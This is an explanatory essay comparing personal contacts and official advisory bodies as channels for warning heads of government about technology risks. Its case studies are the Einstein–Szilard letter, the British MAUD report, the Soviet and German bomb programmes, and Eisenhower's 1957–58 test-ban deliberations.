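# How heads of government learn about technology risks: personal contacts and official advisory bodies

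## How does a warning about a technology reach a head of government?

Few heads of government have studied the technologies they make decisions about, such as nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence, so they depend on other people to tell them when one has become dangerous. Some of these people are official advisers, while others have no appointment but can reach the leader by letter or in a meeting. The Congressional Research Service, in *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2017), reports that US presidents have always drawn on government scientists and "informal personal contacts", and that they began to add advisory boards and committees only in the early 1930s.

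### The two channels and the science adviser

An informal personal channel is a route to a leader that depends on acquaintance, fame, wealth or trust rather than an appointed advisory role. It may be a letter, a call, a dinner or a private meeting. The best-known example is the letter about uranium that Albert Einstein signed and sent to Franklin Roosevelt in 1939.

A formal advisory body is a committee, council or office with a mandate, a membership and a procedure for advising the government. The main US example today is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), whose members come from outside government. PCAST must follow the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA), which sets rules on balance and openness for such committees.

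A science adviser is both an official source of advice and a personal contact. The post is formal, but it carries little influence unless the leader wants to see the person who holds it. In the United States, one person has often held two titles. As director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the adviser needs Senate confirmation, and Congress can demand testimony. As assistant to the president, the same person gives confidential advice and may decline to testify. Assistants generally get more access to the president than other White House staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. The OSTP title can limit that access, however. *The Rise and Fall of the Science Advisor to the President* (Pielke and Klein, 2009) cites the memoir of D. Allan Bromley, who held both titles under George H. W. Bush. Bromley suspected that colleagues kept the science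 adviser out of the inner circle because Congress might call the OSTP director as a witness.

Advisers' personal closeness to the leader varies even more than their titles do. Neal Lane, one of Bill Clinton's science advisers, told Pielke and Klein that he met with the president some weeks but at other times went three weeks without a meeting. People who had worked on Clinton's campaigns, and who played hearts together, saw the president frequently. Simmons (1975), in *Presidential Science Advice*, a memo to an aide of President Ford, says that Jerome Wiesner had a close and informal relationship with John F. Kennedy, while Wiesner's successor, Donald Hornig, served Lyndon Johnson for five years and had no access to him.

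Congress tried to fix this in 1976 by making the science adviser the head of an agency inside the president's own office. Atkinson observed, in a discussion of cabinet-level science advice, that this could not guarantee the result. Skolnikoff and Brooks (1975), one a former member of the science adviser's staff and the other a former member of the president's outside advisory committee, had predicted as much in *Science Advice in the White House?* They argued that no law can create a close advisory role, because each president has a working style that others cannot determine.

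### The official bodies since 1933

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1933 | Franklin Roosevelt creates the Science Advisory Board. |
| 1951 | Harry Truman sets up the Science Advisory Committee inside the Office of Defense Mobilization, a Korean War agency. |
| 1957 | After the Soviet satellite Sputnik, Dwight Eisenhower moves the committee into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC). |
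| 1973 | Richard Nixon ends PSAC and abolishes the White House science office that supported it. |
| 1976 | Congress passes, and Gerald Ford signs, the law that creates OSTP. |
| 1990 | George H. W. Bush creates PCAST. |
| 2026 | Donald Trump names the first 13 members of the present PCAST. |

The 1951 date for the committee's start comes from *Public advocates, private advisors* (2024), a history of PCAST that draws on archives and interviews with 19 former members. The Congressional Research Service gives 1946, although its own table lists no chair before 1951. The committee moved into the White House on 21 November 1957, seven weeks after Sputnik, according to AIP's *United States. President’s Science Advisory Committee*.

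*President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026), the White House announcement of the current council, oversimplifies in stating that every president since Roosevelt had set up a committee of this kind. Jimmy Carter abolished the council that Ford left behind, and Ronald Reagan's reported to the science adviser, not to the president.

Britain's counterpart is the Council for Science and Technology, founded in 1993, which advises the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Under its *Terms of reference*, it meets the Prime Minister at least once a year. In the European Union, seven Chief Scientific Advisors advise the College of Commissioners, according to the European Commission's *About the advisors*. The Commission had earlier tried having a single adviser to its president.

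### From warning to action

A warning has to pass five steps before it changes anything. Someone must notice the danger, gain access to the leader, win the leader's attention and be believed. Then officials must carry out the leader's order. A channel can work well at one step and fail at the next. Even if a warning had a four-in-five chance at each step, independently of the others, it would get through all five only about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

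Skolnikoff and Brooks wrote that for almost every crisis of the 1970s, an earlier report from PSAC or the White House science office had foreseen the problem and recommended research on it. Both men had worked inside this system, so pride may have led them to overstate its foresight. But they had no motive to invent their other claim, that almost none of these reports reached top policy-makers with enough force to produce action.

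Access depends heavily on gatekeepers, the people who decide which visitors and papers reach the leader. Hornig, unable to see Johnson, sent memos so long and complicated that Johnson's staff attached short notes explaining them, so his advice reached the president through the staff's interpretation. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's first science adviser, by contrast got on fairly well with the president and used the relationship to go around the budget office and other centres of power in the White House. By Simmons's account, he "swiftly came to grief".

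A warning can reach a leader's desk and still get little attention. Skolnikoff and Brooks complained that the science office's energy report left out what a supply problem could do to the economy and foreign policy, and that the food report failed to show how a world shortage might embarrass an administration. They saw these omissions as a fault in the analysis as well as the presentation, because the scientists had treated political consequences as outside their responsibility. Good drafting cannot solve another problem. Most warnings about new technologies are proposals to prevent harms that have not yet happened, and Simmons writes that such proposals "invariably lost out" to demands for help with existing troubles.

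A leader may also believe the adviser and still decide otherwise. Carter's political staff wanted him to promise that the country would get 20% of its energy from renewable sources by 2000. Frank Press, the science adviser, judged the goal unachievable and refused to endorse it, but Carter adopted it anyway. Press later wrote that on this and several other occasions Carter accepted the technical evaluation but took another course for political reasons, which Press thought reasonable for a president.

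Some orders are never carried out. Edward David, who succeeded DuBridge as Nixon's adviser, told Pielke and Klein about a meeting at which Nixon demanded an end to all federal funding for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose president had annoyed the White House. David did nothing. John Ehrlichman, one of Nixon's closest aides, telephoned and advised him to keep doing nothing, and the order lapsed. The story rests on David's memory more than thirty years later. Few people would regret the outcome, but officials can let a sensible order lapse in the same way.

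British evidence on this last step is more systematic. In *A review of the Council for Science and Technology* (2021), the Government Office for Science followed three of the Council's letters to the Prime Minister and interviewed 24 people who had worked on the advice or on its use. The government acted on every recommendation in a 2018 letter about regulating new technology and on three of the four in a 2017 letter about technology for social care. It enacted some of the recommendations in a 2016 letter on entrepreneurship education, partly enacted others and dropped some. Interviewees put the differences down to eight factors. Several of these concern what happened after the letter arrived, such as whether Council members followed it up and whether anyone in government was responsible for carrying out the recommendations.

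### How the channels differ

Personal contacts are usually faster than official bodies, because a friend can telephone the same evening. PCAST must give at least 15 days' public notice of a meeting, and the British council meets quarterly, although its independent co-chair may answer an urgent request on behalf of the members. Officials can move faster under a deadline, but still much more slowly than a phone call. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reported that a new White House task force had 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI.

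Committees offer a wider range of expertise than a single visitor, though the visitor's knowledge may be very deep. PCAST had 24 members on average between 1990 and 2023, and its working groups bring in more outsiders. But a committee can grow too large. George W. Bush's council reached 35 members, and its co-chairs told their successors that this was too many to manage and that a quarter had become inactive. Breadth can also weaken a group's cohesion. Simmons credited PSAC's early success partly to its members having worked together on wartime radar and the atomic bomb, and attributed part of its decline to their replacement by "comparative strangers" as its work spread to pesticides, food and the environment. Brooks considered PSAC's specialised knowledge less important than its role as a "transducer", an intermediary that turned what specialists knew into something policy-makers could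 use.

Neither channel guarantees independence. A private visitor owes the government nothing but may have a financial interest in the advice they give. Committee members have passed some vetting, but the leader chooses them. FACA requires a membership "fairly balanced" in its points of view but leaves the president wide freedom to decide what balance means. PCAST members receive waivers for their financial conflicts of interest and serve at the president's pleasure, and the president's science adviser has normally chaired or co-chaired the council. Formally separate bodies can also be less independent in practice. In November 2026, PBS News carried a story (*AP sources*, 2026) that staff at the Commerce Department's AI centre, nominally an independent division, were reporting informally to a White House office. Both channels therefore risk capture, in which advice is bent toward the interests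 of the people it concerns.

Official bodies look strongest in their written record. The British council publishes its letters to the Prime Minister, the replies and its minutes. PCAST publishes final reports and approved minutes but keeps its drafts and internal correspondence closed, and it has not always published even the reports willingly. Under George H. W. Bush, it held 11 closed meetings in three years. It released all seven of its reports together in December 1992, after a group of publishers sued.

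A record of advice matters because it lets other people challenge it. When someone makes a claim to a president over dinner, no rival expert is there to correct it. Committee members can object to a colleague's claim before the advice goes up, but complete openness may make them less willing to do so. *Public advocates, private advisors* argues that PCAST's closed sessions allow franker debate and could improve its recommendations, and Brooks considered FACA's requirement that agendas be announced in advance "even more problematical" than the freedom of information law. A committee therefore has to give up some public scrutiny to get more criticism from its own members, or the reverse.

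Finally, a standing committee should have a lasting influence that a single conversation lacks, because it has a staff and meets again. The co-chairs of the British council may ask ministers to justify decisions that depart from its advice. In the United States this advantage is weaker than it looks, because presidents have often disbanded the boards they inherited. Riddle (2026), in *The U.S. relied on these science advisers*, reported that the Trump administration had dismissed hundreds of the outside experts who volunteer advice to federal agencies. A council can also formally exist without ever meeting the leader, as PCAST did during Trump's first term.

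### Why the evidence is hard to read

Historians know of some warnings that succeeded through personal contacts, but not how many failed, because nobody keeps a list of the letters that a secretary filed unread. Official bodies' neglected reports, by contrast, sit in archives where anyone can count them. A simple comparison of known cases will therefore tend to make personal contacts look more effective than they are. It can also understate their influence, because a private conversation that changed a leader's mind may leave no record. Even large decisions can be hard to attribute. Fourteen years after Kennedy decided to send Americans to the moon, Simmons could say only that the best available information pointed to Vice President Johnson and the space council, rather than the science adviser, as the main influences on the decision.

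Leaders choose whether to hear from personal contacts or official bodies, rather than being assigned to one at random, and they choose differently in a crisis. One historian quoted by Pielke and Klein found that Eisenhower saw more scientists in the two weeks after Sputnik than in the whole year before. The same shock brought the President's Science Advisory Committee into the White House. The timing alone cannot show how much of the committee's early influence came from its design and how much from a frightened public and a president who needed to show action. Pielke and Klein think the science adviser was highly influential only briefly, just after Sputnik, and that scientists have since treated those years as a golden age.

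Advisers' own testimony also needs careful reading, though they are less boastful than one might expect. Many of the seven advisers who lectured at the University of Colorado in 2005 and 2006 admitted that presidents had frequently ignored or rejected their advice, according to Physics Today's *What it takes to be a presidential science adviser*. Such admissions deserve more weight than claims of influence.

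Deliberate evaluation has barely begun. The Government Office for Science found only weak evidence on whether scientific advisory committees work, and its own review shows why better evidence is hard to get. The review had no control group, and the Office chose three of the eight letters that met its basic criteria partly because their recommendations had fared differently. That is a sensible way to learn why some advice succeeds and other advice fails, but it doesn't show how often a prime minister acts on the Council's advice, let alone what would have happened if a friend had given the same warning.

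## What did the Einstein–Szilard letter achieve?

Einstein signed his letter about uranium in August 1939. A friend of Franklin Roosevelt's took it to him, and Roosevelt appointed a committee within days of receiving it, but the government spent little on uranium research for the next two years. The United States began serious work towards an atomic bomb only after a British committee had concluded that one was feasible and Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, had explained that conclusion to Roosevelt in October 1941.

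### From Szilard to Roosevelt

In late 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin discovered that uranium nuclei can split when neutrons hit them. This process, called fission, releases a great deal of energy. If each split also releases more than one neutron, those neutrons can split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which might be used in a power station or, if it ran fast enough, in a bomb.

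Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist who had fled Germany when Hitler took power, was better prepared than most of his colleagues for the discovery of fission. In the mid-1930s he had patented the idea of a chain reaction and asked the British government to keep the patent secret, hoping that officials would take an interest. He then knew of no nuclear process that would make it work. The historian Alex Wellerstein said in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (Grace, 2014) that people at the time saw Szilard as something of a crank, perhaps accurately. After fission was discovered, Szilard set up a small experiment and found the extra neutrons he needed.

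The physicists tried an official route first. According to Smyth's official 1945 history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, George Pegram of Columbia University telephoned the Navy Department in March 1939 and arranged for officials to meet Enrico Fermi, who was also studying chain reactions. The Navy expressed interest and asked to be kept informed, but did nothing more.

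Szilard next planned to warn the Belgian government, not Roosevelt, because he feared that Germany would get the uranium Belgium was mining in the Congo. Einstein knew the Queen of Belgium. In July, Szilard and Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian-born physicist, visited Einstein at a holiday cabin on Long Island, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017). When they explained that atomic bombs might be possible, Einstein replied that he had not even thought about it, according to the encyclopedia article *Einstein–Szilard letter*. He was unwilling to write to the queen, but he dictated a letter for the Belgian ambassador.

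Gustav Stolper, an economist and friend of Szilard's, suggested reaching the president through Alexander Sachs, a Wall Street economist who was a longtime friend and unofficial adviser of Roosevelt's. Sachs promised to deliver a statement in person. Szilard reworked Einstein's draft into a letter to the president and went back to Long Island with Edward Teller, who drove. Teller told the Academy of Achievement that Szilard took a letter out of his pocket, and that Einstein read it carefully and signed it.

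Einstein's biographer Walter Isaacson, quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*, writes that Einstein was deeply involved in writing the letter, revising it and deciding how to get it to Roosevelt. But his name mattered more than his knowledge of fission. The FDR Library's *Found in the Archives* (2011) explains that the physicists chose him because he was internationally famous and already knew the Roosevelts.

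Einstein's letter is dated 2 August 1939 and reproduced in *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997). He wrote that scientists would almost certainly achieve a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium in the immediate future. He called it "conceivable - though much less certain" that this would lead to extremely powerful bombs. A single bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port but might be too heavy for an aircraft. Einstein advised the government to secure a supply of uranium ore and to speed up the experiments, if necessary with money from private donors. He ended with two signs of German interest: Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and the son of a senior German official was attached to a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating some of the American work.

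Szilard (1939), in *Memorandum of Leo Szilard*, a technical note that went to Roosevelt with the letter, explained that all the experiments so far had relied on slow neutrons. Nobody yet knew whether a chain reaction would also work with fast neutrons. If it did, Szilard thought it would be easy to construct "extremely dangerous bombs". British scientists would answer the question about fast neutrons before the Americans did.

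Sachs had the final draft by 15 August but did not see Roosevelt until 11 October, ten weeks after the date on the letter. He worried that the president might overlook or misunderstand a written document, according to the Library of Congress' *Einstein's Fateful Letter*, so he waited for a meeting. He thought public figures were "punch-drunk with printer's ink" and wanted Roosevelt to hear the material read aloud. Then war broke out in Europe and Roosevelt had no time for him. Szilard grew impatient and considered finding another messenger. As a friend of the president, Sachs could bypass the secretaries, but he still had to wait for an appointment.

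Accounts differ on what Sachs read out. According to the Library of Congress, he read Einstein's letter and added comments. In the Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, he read from his own cover letter and summarised Einstein's main points. The museum also describes a summary, which covered nuclear power and medicine before bombs. Sachs believed that no scientist could have sold the idea to Roosevelt. In the museum's version, the president quickly grasped the point ("What you are after is to see the Nazis don't blow us up") and told his aide, General Edwin Watson, that the matter required action. In the Department of Energy's version, Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about where to find the money, and Sachs won him over at breakfast the next morning. If that is right, the letter would probably have failed without the second conversation.

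Roosevelt replied on 19 October that he had convened a board made up of the head of the Bureau of Standards and representatives of the Army and Navy (Roosevelt, 1939, *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*). Einstein had proposed a somewhat different arrangement, in which one person who had the president's confidence would link the government with the physicists, perhaps "in an inofficial capacity". This would in effect have been a second personal channel rather than a committee.

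### The uranium committee

The Advisory Committee on Uranium first met on 21 October 1939, ten days after Sachs's first conversation with Roosevelt. Its chairman was Lyman Briggs, a physicist who directed the National Bureau of Standards, and its other two members were an Army colonel and a Navy commander. Sachs, Szilard, Wigner and Teller attended as guests. Fermi refused to come because of a dispute with the Navy Department, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, so Teller represented him. On 1 November the committee sent Roosevelt a report that mentioned both atomic power and an atomic bomb. It recommended buying four tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide.

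The money took nearly four months to arrive, and it was a small sum. In February 1940 Briggs told Watson that the Army and Navy had provided $6,000. Fermi and Szilard needed it to test whether graphite could slow neutrons without absorbing too many of them, since a chain reaction in ordinary uranium depended on this.

Szilard and his allies then went back to the personal channel. The wording of Einstein's next letter, of 7 March 1940, shows that he meant it for an intermediary, who was free to "relay this information to the President", although writers often describe it as his second letter to Roosevelt. Sachs forwarded it on 15 March. Einstein reported that Germany had extended its secret uranium research to a second institute in Berlin. He also mentioned that Szilard would soon publish a detailed method for setting up a chain reaction unless someone held up the paper. *How Albert Einstein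 Helped Blackmail President Roosevelt Over Manhattan Project Funding*, an article that draws on Szilard's biographer William Lanouette, treats this as a threat to get more funding. Einstein's wording was milder, since he only raised the question of whether something ought to be done.

Roosevelt's reply to Sachs, a copy of which is in Szilard's papers, was friendly but changed little. On 5 April he asked Watson to arrange another meeting and suggested including Briggs. The committee met again on 27 April. By then its members had heard that the Germans had set aside a large part of a Berlin institute for uranium research, and most of those present seemed to want the work to go faster. According to Smyth, they made no definite recommendations because the graphite measurements were not finished.

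Two days before that meeting, Einstein had written again, this time to Briggs. He supported Sachs's idea for a non-profit organisation, with its own trustees, that could raise public and private money and run the experiments on a larger scale. Sachs sent Roosevelt a copy of the letter on 11 May. Germany had just invaded Belgium, and Sachs pointed out that the United States might now lose access to the Congo's uranium. He asked to see the president the following week.

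The graphite results were good. On 15 June 1940, specialists whom Briggs had called together estimated that the next experiments would cost about $140,000, more than 20 times the February grant. The same day, Roosevelt placed the uranium committee under the new National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), which Bush chaired. Columbia received a contract for $40,000 in November. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000 in total, while the budget for radar research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology alone had reached several million dollars.

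Briggs's caution explains part of this. The Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium* describes a committee willing to proceed only on a small scale and "a step or two at a time", despite Sachs's and Szilard's enthusiasm. When Bush reorganised it in 1940, he added five scientists but kept out anyone foreign-born, in deference to the Army and Navy, so the people who had raised the alarm could advise the committee but not belong to it. The caution was understandable. In 1939 Fermi himself had thought fission bombs too speculative to worry much about, and nobody in the United States had shown that a bomb could be small enough to use.

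### The British report and Bush's meeting with Roosevelt

Two refugees at the University of Birmingham worked that out early in 1940. Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, explains that Otto Frisch asked Rudolf Peierls what would happen in a large sample of pure uranium-235, the form of uranium that Niels Bohr had identified as the one that splits readily. Peierls had already published a formula for the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction with fast neutrons. Using rough estimates, they calculated a critical mass of about 600 grams, which was too low by a factor of more than 70. The modern figure is about 46 kilograms, but their main conclusion still held because an aircraft could have carried that amount too.

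Frisch and Peierls's memorandum had a three-page summary in plain language and a seven-page technical appendix. It covered the bomb's power, its radioactive fallout, a way to set it off and the possibility that it would kill too many civilians for Britain to use it. They also asked the government to keep the report secret, since Germany might not yet have had the idea (Frisch and Peierls, 1940, *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*).

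Frisch and Peierls gave the paper to Marcus Oliphant, the head of their department, rather than trying to reach the prime minister. Oliphant sent it to Henry Tizard, the chairman of a government committee on the science of air warfare. Tizard asked the physicist George Thomson to convene a group to study the question. The group became the MAUD Committee. Britain, like the United States, barred the refugees from membership, but Thomson kept Frisch and Peierls on as consultants.

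The committee finished its report in July 1941. It estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would produce an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb and that it could be ready in about two years, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Frederick Lindemann (Lord Cherwell), the scientist closest to Winston Churchill, then wrote the prime minister a minute about it. A copy survives in a file that begins on 29 August 1941, according to The National Archives' *Tube Alloys Project*. Churchill approved a British bomb programme on 30 August, according to a blog post, Perfect for Roquefort Cheese's *tube alloys* (2022).

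The MAUD report reached Roosevelt less directly. On 11 July a review by the US National Academy of Sciences disappointed Bush. A few days later the NDRC's liaison office in London sent him and his deputy, James Conant, a draft of the report. Briggs had also received the British findings, but Wellerstein says that he did not share them. Oliphant came to the United States, learned of this and spent his time persuading leading American scientists of the report's conclusions. *A bomb without Einstein?* (Wellerstein, 2014) treats this visit as the moment when the British got Bush's attention. Bush already had the draft, so Oliphant probably added more pressure than new information. The visit may have had more effect on other physicists, several of whom urged Bush that autumn to push the work forward.

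Unlike Briggs and Szilard, Bush could combine the work of an official body with the reach of a personal contact. In 1940 he allied himself with Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest adviser, who helped him persuade the president to create the NDRC. In June 1941 he became director of a more powerful body, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, where he had a staff and a budget and reported to Roosevelt personally.

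Vannevar Bush met Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace on 9 October 1941, almost exactly two years after Sachs's visit. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* reports that Bush summarised the British findings, discussed the cost and duration of a project and stressed the uncertainty. Roosevelt told him to work as fast as possible on research and development, but to come back for permission before moving to production. Roosevelt also said he could find the money, and he limited discussion of policy to six people, including himself and Bush.

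Bush had not waited for the Academy's new review, which arrived on 6 November and broadly confirmed the British conclusions. The reviewers put the critical mass at between 2 and 100 kilograms and the cost of separating enough uranium-235 at $50–100 million. Bush forwarded their findings on 27 November, ten days before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, and Roosevelt returned them on 19 January 1942 with a handwritten "OK". In March, Roosevelt wrote in *Roosevelt's Memo to Bush* (1942) that time was "very much of the essence". Bush made the final push for production late in 1942, estimating a cost of $400 million. The project eventually cost $2 billion.

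### Was the letter vital?

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says there is "no doubt" that the letter was vital, and that it led to the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. It bases this on the sequence of events: the letter produced the Uranium Committee, which later became the body that developed the bomb.

Wellerstein thinks very little would have changed if nobody had written the letter. Roosevelt had already heard about fission, and the Naval Research Laboratory was already looking into it, so a similar committee would probably have appeared elsewhere in the government. The actual committee was meant to fund experiments, not to build a weapon, and by 1941 it had concluded that a bomb was possible in theory but unlikely to come soon. Wellerstein credits the British with the change of course and says Bush was probably the most important person in getting the Manhattan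 Project started.

Most of the evidence supports Wellerstein. The $300,000 the government had approved by November 1941 was about 0.015% of the bomb's final cost. The British draft reached Bush through the NDRC's London office, which existed because Bush and Hopkins had wanted to organise science for war, not because of anything Einstein had signed. Smyth mentions the letter only in passing, as support for Sachs, and attributes the decision to enlarge the programme to the Academy's review and the information from Britain. Smyth had joined the uranium committee in 1941 and may have preferred to credit official bodies, but he had little reason to flatter the British.

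The best case for the letter is more modest. The first grant paid for the measurement that showed graphite would probably work. This helped Fermi and Szilard develop the first nuclear reactor, which Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Reactors could produce plutonium, a second material for bombs. The committee also kept several physicists on uranium who might otherwise have gone to other war work, as Wellerstein acknowledges. Without the letter, this research might have started some months later. But the committee may have done some harm, because Roosevelt could assume that someone was dealing with the problem while Briggs kept the British findings to himself.

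Wellerstein admits that all this is speculative. He told Grace that serious historians of physics would not find his account very controversial, but that he puts the case more strongly than most of them do. He attributes the letter's fame to the US government, which slipped it into many early copies of Smyth's history after the bombing of Japan. Einstein was a well-known pacifist, and if even he had thought the work necessary, it was harder for others to object.

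### How the discovery reached Stalin and the German army

Soviet scientists learned of fission from the same journals as everyone else. In July 1940 the Academy of Sciences set up a Uranium Commission to coordinate research, according to *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025). But most experts expected practical uses to take a long time. Maslov, a physicist in Kharkov, tried to bypass them. In *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941), he wrote that uranium could very probably serve as an explosive and asked for a special laboratory as soon as possible. Leading scientists in Moscow had strongly criticised the idea, and his appeal had no effect. After the German invasion in June 1941, nuclear research stopped and most physicists moved to other war work.

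Georgy Flyorov, who had co-discovered the spontaneous fission of uranium, revived the subject in 1942. He noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on fission and concluded, correctly, that the Americans had a secret project. Szilard was partly responsible for the missing papers, because he had been urging physicists since 1939 to stop publishing on chain reactions. Flyorov failed to convince his colleagues or government officials, so in April he wrote to Stalin.

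Stalin's spies had already told the government more than Flyorov could. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) reports that a Soviet agent in London had confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb. Soviet intelligence also obtained a copy of the MAUD report. According to History Today's *Radioactive Leak*, Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the British and Americans might be trying to lure the Soviet Union into wasting its resources. Officials consulted several scientists without telling them about the intelligence, and Stalin decided to go ahead.

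A 1995 review in *The New York Review of Books* of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb says it is unclear whether Flyorov's letter alone would have made any difference. In *Bomb Geographies*, Högselius and Klüppelberg credit the secret reports with turning the Kremlin's attention to its nuclear scientists.

Even then, the Soviet programme was small. The order of 28 September 1942, reproduced in the Wilson Center Digital Archive as *Decree No. 2352 cc of Ukrainian State Committee of Defence* (1942), required the Academy to resume research and report by April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. The main laboratory had about 100 staff in 1944, including support workers. Its director, Igor Kurchatov, complained to Beria that year that the situation was "completely unsatisfactory". Stalin made the bomb a top industrial priority on 20 August 1945. The United States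 had destroyed Hiroshima two weeks earlier, so he hardly needed advice to know that the weapon worked.

In Germany the warning came only weeks after Pegram's telephone call to the US Navy. In April 1939 Paul Harteck, a physical chemist in Hamburg who also advised the army, and his assistant Wilhelm Groth wrote directly to Erich Schumann, who headed research at the army's weapons office. Weapons and Warfare quotes their prediction that the first country to use the new explosive would have an "unsurpassable advantage over the others". Harteck wrote partly to get funding. He said after the war that there was no support for scientific research in those days, and the army had money.

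The German army took the letter seriously enough to act before the war began. It founded a nuclear section in June 1939, took over a rival civilian project in August and assembled the country's leading nuclear physicists in September, according to *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023). In December Werner Heisenberg, the best known of these physicists, gave the army a sound basic theory of reactors. He also concluded that an explosive would require almost pure uranium-235, which would take an enormous technical effort to produce, if it was possible at all.

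By late 1941 Germany's military position had worsened, and the army wanted to concentrate on projects that could produce results within about nine months. It gave up control of the uranium work. In June 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, met Heisenberg, other scientists and senior officers. Speer was the first Nazi leader to show interest in an atomic bomb, according to Popp and de Klerk. Heisenberg was sceptical, and Speer concluded that Germany would not have a bomb before the war ended. The whole project employed fewer than 100 people and cost about a thousandth as much as the Manhattan Project.

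Popp and de Klerk argue that the German scientists deliberately avoided progress so that politicians would not demand a bomb. This is possible, but much of their own evidence fits a simpler explanation. Heisenberg seems to have sincerely believed the task was too large, the army wanted quick results, and nobody with influence over Hitler was pressing for the project.

### Comparing the four countries

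| Country | First or best-known warning | Route | Time until a serious programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Einstein and Szilard to Roosevelt, August 1939 | Sachs, a friend of the president | 26 months, until Roosevelt told Bush to speed up research |
| Britain | Frisch and Peierls to the government, March 1940 | Oliphant, Tizard and the MAUD Committee, then Lindemann to Churchill | About 17 months, until Churchill's approval |
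| Soviet Union | Flyorov to Stalin, April 1942 | A direct letter, alongside spies' reports | 5 months until a small research programme, 40 months until a crash programme |
| Germany | Harteck and Groth to the army, April 1939 | A direct letter to the weapons office | Never; after 38 months Speer concluded that a bomb would come too late |

Churchill, Roosevelt and Stalin all acted after receiving the conclusions of the MAUD report. Lindemann took them to Churchill, Bush took them to Roosevelt, and spies took them to Moscow. In the report, a group of physicists estimated how much uranium a bomb needed and how soon it might be ready, and judged whether an aircraft could carry it. Neither Einstein nor Flyorov could offer a leader such an assessment. But the MAUD committee existed only because two refugees had written an unrequested memorandum and Oliphant knew whom to send it to.

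The comparison therefore supports using the two channels for different purposes. A letter can get a leader's attention, but a programme needs a body that can judge the science and has someone to take its conclusions to the leader. Briggs's committee could write to the president through Watson, but it had little ambition and, at first, few scientists. The German army had excellent scientists and an early start, but no advocate near the top of the government.

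However, the countries also differed in ways that had nothing to do with advice. About two-thirds of the Manhattan Project's $2 billion went to producing uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, and Popp and de Klerk judge that Germany could not have made such an effort. The British thought that the bomb was too hard for Britain to build but feasible for the United States. Stalin was weighing whether to pursue a bomb while German armies were advancing through his country. Roosevelt sent Bush his written approval six weeks after Pearl Harbor, so it is impossible to separate the effect of Bush's briefing from that of the war. The four cases are also not independent, because the British findings influenced what happened in Washington and Moscow.

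### A warning about a rival's weapon

Einstein and Szilard had good but incomplete information about Germany. Einstein was right that Germany had stopped selling uranium abroad, since German officials had arranged an export ban that spring or summer. His letter of March 1940 was also largely accurate. The army had seized half of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in January and forced out its director. Einstein reported this less than two months later, although he named the wrong man as the new leader. The refugees could not see how small the German effort was or how little support it had, and Sachs, an economist, was in no position to question them on this. Personal contacts could therefore pass on a false alarm about the scale of a rival's programme along with accurate facts about its existence.

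The letter's proposals also suited a president who was preparing for a possible war. Einstein did not ask for a bomb outright, but he urged Roosevelt to secure uranium ore and speed up research, which in effect meant trying to build a bomb before Germany did. A leader can accept such a request more easily than one to give up or delay a weapon that his own country could have. The letter's success in 1939 is therefore weak evidence about how leaders respond to warnings that call for restraint. Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb". In March 1945 he signed another letter to Roosevelt, asking him to hear Szilard's concerns about atomic policy, but Roosevelt died on 12 April before seeing it.

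## What did a standing committee tell Eisenhower that his visitors had not?

On 24 June 1957, three physicists told Dwight Eisenhower that they could make hydrogen bombs with very little radioactive fallout if the United States kept testing. In April 1958, the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) concluded that the country would do better to stop testing, because a ban would preserve an American lead that further tests would erode. Eisenhower decided that August to suspend testing. Because the same president heard both arguments within ten months, the test ban is a useful case for comparing personal contacts with official advisory bodies, although much else changed in between.

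### The "clean bomb" visit

The visitors were Ernest Lawrence, Edward Teller and Mark Mills, all of the University of California. The Federation of American Scientists' *Test Ban* (1957), a newsletter article from that autumn, reports their claim that they already knew how to cut fallout by 95% and could make it "essentially negligible" with further work. They strongly implied that this would take another four or five years of tests. At the time, American negotiators in London were proposing a temporary suspension of testing.

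A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to start a fusion reaction. Most of the fallout comes from fission, so designers could make a bomb "cleaner" by getting more of its energy from fusion. But the military wanted bombs light enough for missiles, and one way to get more power from a small bomb was to surround the fusion fuel with enriched uranium, which added fission. Livermore, the California weapons laboratory that Teller went on to head, was developing such a bomb, according to *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*, part of the source notes to *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, a history of nuclear weapons scientists.

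The visit complicated Eisenhower's policy but did not reverse it. Two days later, he predicted "an absolutely clean bomb" within a few years, which went further than the physicists, who had told reporters that their weapons were 96% "pure". He also said that he would still seek a test ban under strict conditions, even if it slowed the work. John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, had heard the physicists too and had written to urge him not to change his position.

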